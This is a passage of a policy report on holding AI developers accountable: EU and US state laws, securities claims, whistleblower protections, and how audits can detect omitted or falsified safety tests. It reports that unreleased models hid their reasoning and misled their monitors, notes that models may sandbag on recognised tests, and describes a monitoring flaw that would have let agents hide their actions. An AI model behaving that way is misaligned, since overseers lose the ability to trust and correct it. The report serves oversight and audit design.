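The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission may request documents and information from a developer. If the developer intentionally or negligently gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

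This rule suits the omitted test much better because it covers "incomplete" information. If the Commission requested every test of the model's hacking ability and received only the 8 per cent result, it could fine the company for carelessness without showing that anyone had drawn the wrong conclusion. The fine could be up to €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

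But the rule applies only to answers, so the Commission has to request the right information. A developer could fully answer a request for the data behind its published risk report and still leave out the second test. TEPCO's manager told his staff to withhold the higher tsunami heights unless the regulator explicitly asked for them, and an AI developer's managers could give the same instruction.

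The Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, gives the Commission some information without a request. Signatories must send it a report on each covered model and tell it about serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The Code also requires them to describe a model's use, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models", but Charnock and colleagues found that it, too, does not specify what to disclose about internal deployments.

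| Law | Applies from | Who might find the omitted test | What the authority must show | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | Employees, or the attorney general after a tip-off | The report was materially misleading, and the good-faith exception does not apply | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 2027 | Employees, or the oversight office if it requires more reporting | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million |
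| SB 315 (Illinois) | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Employees or the auditor | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | Employees, or the Commission if it asks | An answer was incomplete through intent or negligence | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Claims by investors and consumers

Anthropic's shares are now publicly traded, and people who bought shares issued in the offering can also sue over a false statement or misleading omission in its registration statement, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover losses measured from the offering price. That became relevant on 24 November 2026, when the shares fell below that price for the first time in premarket trading, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The fall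 is not evidence that Anthropic misled anyone, and a company can reduce damages by showing that something else caused the loss.

Suppose the invented developer had sold shares and warned investors that its tests "may" underestimate its models. If it already had the 31 per cent result, the warning could be misleading, because it would present something the company knew had happened as only a possibility.

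A risk report is usually separate from the registration statement, so investors misled by the report would have a harder case. They would normally sue under Rule 10b-5, the general rule against securities fraud, and would have to prove that the company acted intentionally or recklessly and that the deception caused their losses. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone does not break this rule, but a half-truth can. Reporting the 8 per cent without the 31 could be a half-truth. Publishing nothing about hacking would be safer, which again gives developers a reason to stay silent. A developer that exaggerated its model's abilities to attract investors could also be liable.

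The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is investigating AI developers, enforces a ban on deceiving consumers. The FTC does not have to prove intent, but it must show that a claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. An advertisement that falsely calls a model safe would probably meet that test, but a misleading technical report written for regulators might not.

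The FTC's power to gather evidence may be more useful than its power to punish. It can order a company to hand over documents, answer written questions and provide witnesses, and it can ask a court to enforce the order. It could therefore demand every test result and the messages about which results to publish. It generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order against further deception and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

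### California's case against OpenAI

In February 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. No penalty appears to have followed. The dispute shows how a developer can benefit from unclear wording in its own framework.

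The state has pursued the later security incidents much harder. California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a subpoena served on OpenAI at the end of September, in an inquiry that included the attack on Hugging Face. Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic that day.

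California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. According to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the suit accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims.

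These allegations are unproven. California also has older laws against deceptive business practices, so a victory for Bonta might not settle how courts should interpret SB 53. The lawsuit could still reveal a lot, because the state can seek staff messages about the warning signs OpenAI missed, which the METR and Redwood investigators had no mandate to examine.

### Which employees can speak, and to whom

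An engineer who knew about the 31 per cent result could report it under SB 53, with some protection from retaliation. The law covers employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. They need only reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's reporting rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

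SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out many people who might notice a misleading report. A salesperson or a researcher on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct. Legislators also removed contractors from SB 53's protections, although contractors often test models. SB 53 does not protect employees who go to journalists either.

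If the developer punished the engineer, the engineer could sue. The engineer would have to show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. A court could make the developer pay the engineer's legal fees.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern, and share reports at least once a quarter with directors and officers, except anyone the report accuses. OpenAI's independent directors had nothing like this in 2023, when they relied on screenshots that Murati had passed to Sutskever.

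Illinois copied most of these protections in SB 315, but not California's private right to sue. The law prohibits retaliation but does not include it among the violations it penalises, so an employee would have to use the state's general Whistleblower Act. New York's amended law dropped the original's protections for employees, so staff there must also rely on a general whistleblower law. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 and protects a much wider group, including contractors and former staff.

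Officials can also expose an informant, as happened in the TEPCO case. SB 53 keeps employees' reports out of public records and requires the attorney general to protect employees' confidentiality in an annual summary. But when the attorney general passes an individual report to another agency, officials must consider trade secrets and security, and the law does not mention the employee's identity. Other state rules may protect it.

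### Confidentiality agreements and company policies

Most AI researchers sign agreements to keep company information secret. SB 53 forbids developers from using these agreements to stop covered employees from making protected reports, but it does not free employees to publish test results or share them with outside researchers. The right to report a danger also does not include a general right to copy company files, so employees would need to be careful about what they took.

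Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and warned that they could lose their vested shares if they refused. It released them from those agreements in May 2024, after press coverage, and published a policy on raising concerns later that year. In October 2024 Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. These policies go beyond the state laws in some respects, but a company can change its policy, so an employee may reasonably hesitate to rely on it.

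Securities law gives staff another route. Nobody may use a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Because Anthropic's shares are publicly traded, federal law also protects its employees who report suspected shareholder fraud to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. An employee worried about an omitted test could use this route only if they reasonably believed the omission also deceived investors.

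### The warnings of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about models the companies had not released. According to IBTimes UK, Axios cited more than two dozen sources, who described internal models that had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. The sources said the models had been difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control during tests.

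Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reported that some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models, while others thought they could fix the problems. Some employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that safety requirements the company had recently introduced might slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when this cost it money. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* added that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. In these outlets' reports, neither spokesperson disputed that models had hidden their reasoning.

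More than two dozen sources at two companies make it unlikely that the worries came from one disgruntled employee. But Daily Sabah described the sources as people "familiar with internal discussions", which could include people who only heard about the tests from colleagues, as Sutskever heard about the GPT-4 Turbo episode from Murati. The accounts also omit which tests showed the behaviour and how often it happened, so outsiders cannot compare the warnings with the companies' published assessments.

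SB 53 would not protect these employees for talking to Axios. If they went to the attorney general, they would have to describe a specific danger or a violation of the law. Their strongest complaint might be that their company had left the deceptive behaviour out of its summary to the Office of Emergency Services. But the summaries are confidential and many employees may never see them, so an employee who saw a model deceive its monitors might not know whether the company had told the state.

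Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". SB 53 protects disclosures to "a federal authority" but does not make clear whether that includes Congress. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with support from both parties. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report AI security flaws or serious public dangers to regulators or Congress.

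## Audits designed to detect deception

An engineer who sees a model deceive its monitors may never learn whether her employer reported it to the state. An auditor who could read both the test records and the company's confidential summaries could find out by comparing them. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor from 2028, and six technology companies promised in September 2026 to work with one. But an auditor who accepts the company's own list of tests can check every figure on it without discovering that some tests are missing.

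### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish audits by how much they can rule out, from honest error to deliberate deception.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | Main methods | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, from the outside; a few internal documents | The auditor's own tests; interviews about who is responsible for what | Any intentional concealment |
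| 2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the models' inner workings; samples of logs; decision records; staff in several departments | Repeating some internal tests; checking that the audited model is the one in use | Hidden training runs, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data; internal messages about safety; any decision | Continuous monitoring; accounting for computing power | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion between several parties, compromised hardware |
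| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including the physical hardware | Tamper-evident logs; surprise inspections; several separate audit teams | Completely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues stress that audits at the two lower levels may find errors but are less likely to find fraud. At the first level, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At the second, they gather most of the evidence themselves, which should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results. But they still assume that the parts they examine are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

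The invented developer reported its model's score of 8 per cent without hacking tools and left out the 31 per cent it scored with them. A first-level auditor would probably accept the 8 per cent figure unless her own tests gave a higher one. At the second level, she might find the 31 per cent result if the sample of logs she received included it. At the third, she could look through all the logs and the staff messages about them. At the fourth, the auditor assumes the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues based this level partly on arms control, and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

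In January 2026 they considered only the first level achievable right away. They expected auditors to be ready for the second by the middle of the year. They thought the third might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. They roughly estimated that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit $1 million or more, and the upper two levels several million dollars a year. These sums are small for companies worth hundreds of billions, so the shortage of proven methods and qualified people is probably a bigger obstacle than the price.

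Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, nonprofit groups that assess AI models and would gain influence if audits became normal. That interest is a reason to be cautious about their case for more auditing, but it makes their admission about fraud more believable.

### From the list of tests to the logs

An auditor looking for deception would start with a full inventory of the company's models and of every test it planned, ran or dropped. The inventory should reveal the 31 per cent result. It also guards against what Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness, in which an auditor examines a well-controlled public product and never hears about a riskier internal one. But the company compiles the inventory, so a manager who wants to hide a test can leave it out. The auditor can look for omissions by working backwards from records that nobody prepared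 for her. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident did this by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and searching for the matching transcripts.

The auditor can then repeat a sample of the company's tests under the same conditions. If somebody invented a score, the repeat will probably give a different one. A few repeats would also show that a reported 42 was unusually low for a model that normally scores about 50. But repetition can't expose a badly chosen test. If a model scored about 8 per cent because it was tested without hacking tools, it would score about the same again, so the auditor must also be free to change the method. A model may also sandbag, or do badly on purpose when it recognises a test, and it could fool the auditor just as it fooled the company.

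A dishonest company could submit a safer model for audit than the one it uses, much as Volkswagen's cars polluted less in emissions tests than on the road. An auditor can catch this by asking both models the same questions and comparing the statistical patterns of their answers. This would reveal a substitute but not another model that the company hadn't disclosed. A company can also make the same model more dangerous after the audit by giving it new tools or loosening a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to expire automatically when such changes undermine them.

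Decision records, such as release checklists, minutes and logs of warnings sent to managers, show whether the company followed its own rules. They may also help an auditor distinguish a poor choice of test from an attempt to shape the result. For example, the auditor might find a message in which someone requests a cheap test without tools because the full version would exceed 20 per cent. Without that message, the choice would look innocent. However, executives who settle such matters in conversation leave no record, as with the supposed exemption for GPT-4 Turbo. Minutes can also be falsified without looking any less official.

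The auditor should interview staff one at a time, without their managers present. People who attended the same meeting may give conflicting accounts, and an employee whose supervisor told her not to write down a concern may be willing to say it aloud. Interviews will not expose a false story that everyone involved agreed on beforehand or sincerely believes.

Audits that rely on staff interviews work badly if staff are afraid to speak. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, and the public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were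 now afraid to speak. If he is right, an auditor who interviews them and hears no complaints has learned very little.

Compute accounting is another way to check the inventory. The auditor adds up the computing power that the company says it used for each job and compares the total with what its chips actually did. Training a large model takes so much computing power that a hidden run should leave a noticeable gap. The method works much less well for hidden tests, which may use too little computing power to be noticed, and a company could also label secret training as ordinary research. Brundage and colleagues consider compute accounting technically difficult and expect auditors at the lower levels to take most claims about it on trust.

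Tamper-evident logs protect the records that all the other checks depend on. In a common design, each new entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it, so anyone who changes an old entry breaks the chain. If the auditor keeps a copy of the latest code, the company can't secretly rebuild the chain. Such a log would expose someone who changed a test result a month later, but not someone who entered a false result in the first place.

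Such a log also does not help with events it never records. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that, in a summer 2026 exercise at OpenAI, researchers from METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

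### How many records to check

No auditor can read everything, so she usually has to rely on a sample. Suppose 5 per cent of a company's test records are false and the auditor always recognises a false one when she inspects it. Each record she picks at random has a 95 per cent chance of being genuine. If there are many records, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one false record is:

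1 − 0.95ⁿ

If 5 per cent of a company's records are false and the auditor can recognise them, a random sample of 20 records gives a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one, and a sample of 59 gives a 95 per cent chance. The auditor doesn't need a bigger sample for a bigger company, because the chance depends on the share of records that are false and hardly at all on the total number. The chance falls considerably if false records are rarer or harder to recognise.

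| False records | Chance of finding one in 20 | Chance of finding one in 59 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, all recognisable | 64% | 95% | 59 |
| 5%, half of them recognisable | 40% | 78% | 119 |
| 1%, all recognisable | 18% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1%, all recognisable | 2% | 6% | 2,995 |

The bottom row is the most worrying for AI audits, because a developer that wants to stay below a capability threshold may need to falsify only one result. Random sampling is good at finding widespread cheating, such as TEPCO's falsified inspection records, but poor at finding a single falsified result. An auditor should therefore check every record behind the company's most important claims and sample the rest at random.

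These figures no longer hold if the company picks the sample. It could hand over 59 genuine records, and the chance of finding a false one would be zero. The auditor could still truthfully report that she had examined 59 records and found nothing wrong. The same thing happens if the company removes the false records from the list before she chooses, or learns which records she chose early enough to fix the false ones.

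Even an honest reviewer can be limited by which tests it sees. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce explained that it will review "select" internal OpenAI tests of whether models deceive or manipulate people. It may learn a lot about those tests, but unless it can choose them at random, it won't be able to calculate how common any fault is among the others.

### Auditors on the company's own staff

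Internal auditors may be the people best placed to choose their own samples. They can read staff messages without negotiating for access, know which teams run which tests and can stay for years. If they report to the board instead of the chief executive, the directors also gain a source of information that the executives don't control. In 2023, OpenAI's directors could have asked such an auditor to call Jason Kwon about the GPT-4 Turbo exemption.

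An internal auditor's salary and career depend on the company, and outsiders usually don't see the auditor's findings. For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own. The board can reduce the problem by reserving the power to appoint and dismiss the internal auditor, and by giving the internal auditor's reports to the external auditor. Neither step helps if the directors themselves want to keep bad news private.

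Internal audit was rare in the developer frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence may make it more common. President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to have an internal team check that its controls and monitoring work, and to name an independent board committee that receives reports from internal and external auditors. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, which doesn't specify who can dismiss members of the internal team.

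### What companies have put in place

The accord also commits each company to working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord did not create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, so each company can choose its own.

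Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This is useful, but narrower than assessing whether the company has told the truth. The invented developer's monitoring could work perfectly while a manager left the 31 per cent result out of the risk report.

METR had already tried a different arrangement with four of the six companies. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The assessment covered one month. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the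 result the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development so far, which may be right but is METR's opinion of its own work.

Examining four companies at once lets a reviewer compare their responses, which a single audit does not. If three hand over a document and the fourth claims that this is impossible, the reviewer has good grounds to doubt the fourth. But all four took part voluntarily, and a month is too short to discover much that a company is determined to hide. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026.

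Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company for longer, could see much more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing them in in a September 2026 essay, and Sam Altman responded by promising that OpenAI would also give outsiders "employee-like access".

Anthropic has come fairly close to its pledge. In October it gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk-assessment teams. It also encouraged employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks.

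Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, thought the comparison with banks worked against Anthropic, because big banks get teams of inspectors with decades of experience. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicted that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is probably right that they will miss things. They could partly make up for it by choosing some of their reading at random, so that they could tell how typical their findings were.

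OpenAI's arrangements are much more restricted. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Six people from Apollo will spend four months there, investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce will have access for six weeks from early December, and wrote that this access is not comparable to an employee's.

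The restrictions on talking to staff are especially damaging. Apollo's team may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a complaint about a manager would therefore have a reason to stay away. In the same report, Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

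Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can also approve the members of many of the research teams. It is reasonable to screen outsiders for security risks and conflicts of interest, which are the grounds Transluce gives in its own agreement. The objection would be stronger if OpenAI had rejected someone for being too critical, but there is no public evidence that it has.

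In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the four assessments but made the more fundamental criticism that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They focus on whether the models deceive people. That is a serious danger, but an assessor can study it thoroughly without learning what executives told the board.

OpenAI nevertheless presents the assessments as supporting its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The claim seems fair, because the accord covers only controls and monitoring. A company could therefore keep its promise to the White House without letting anyone investigate whether it is honest.

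Under the terms published so far, the arrangements at both companies include parts of the second assurance level. METR's access to Anthropic's staff and tools may go somewhat further. But none of the published terms includes compute accounting or tamper-evident logs, and METR appears to lack the authority to examine whichever decisions it chooses. Neither arrangement appears close to the third level yet.

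### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to please it. Anthropic will pay Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this arrangement with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work and may do it well, but a harsh report could cost Accenture far more than the audit fee.

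The simplest safeguard is to pay auditors the same amount whatever they find, but Brundage and colleagues do not think this is enough, because an auditor may still hope for more work. They would also limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. Other industries often set the limit at 10 or 15 per cent, though it might have to be higher for AI because there are so few leading developers. At the third level, they would require the money to come from someone other than the company being audited. An obvious option is for developers to pay into a common fund and for an independent body to assign the auditors.

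METR already refuses payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models (METR's *Featured Research*). In August 2026, METR reported that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months, so outside funding can support serious work. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI either. But an unpaid evaluator still needs the company to invite it back, and the investigators of the Hugging Face incident admitted that this kind of concern had influenced their drafting. Unlike refusing payment, a legal right of access would address that concern.

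"Who audits the AI auditors?" (Desai, 2026, in *Schellman CEO*) was written by the head of a company that sells such assessments. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for careless or biased work, so auditors would have something to lose by pleasing a client.

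### Publication vetoes and trade secrets

A company that can stop publication can suppress an unfavourable audit. In September, Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports.

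The agreement METR reached with Anthropic later that month is much better. Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's assessments and can ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. But evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, including the biosafety group SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

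It is unclear how narrow the categories will be in practice. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November study of its research pace, but public accounts don't establish whether the new terms applied to that study.

The usual remedy is to let evaluators tell readers when a redaction matters. METR and Redwood lacked this right in their summer exercise. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, but the two groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Transluce can now state publicly whether redactions affected its conclusions, and it will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

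Under its agreement, Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about. Disclosing this restriction does not fix the problem. But Transluce's complete findings will go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, so executives won't control everything the directors learn. Brundage and colleagues think regulators should sometimes receive the full report too. They also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do, which would leave executives with less to gain by refusing.

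Companies have real secrets to protect, and an evaluator could carry them to a competitor. But the information a rival would most like to have, such as how a company trains its models, may also be what an auditor needs to judge the danger. Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to share it safely, including secure devices, work on the company's premises, a small team with special clearance, and waiting periods before an auditor can join a developer. These measures are better than withholding the evidence because the auditor can still read it.

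Other precautions would weaken the audit. The Indian Express reported that the talks had covered having company employees watch the evaluators work, and OpenAI staff accompanied the METR and Redwood researchers on site during the summer exercise. The employees' presence could reveal what an auditor suspects, as could the CIA's search of the Senate investigators' files. Brundage and colleagues instead recommend a secure environment that protects the company's secrets and prevents the company from observing or influencing the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, have tried software for this, but so far only on small systems not in regular use.
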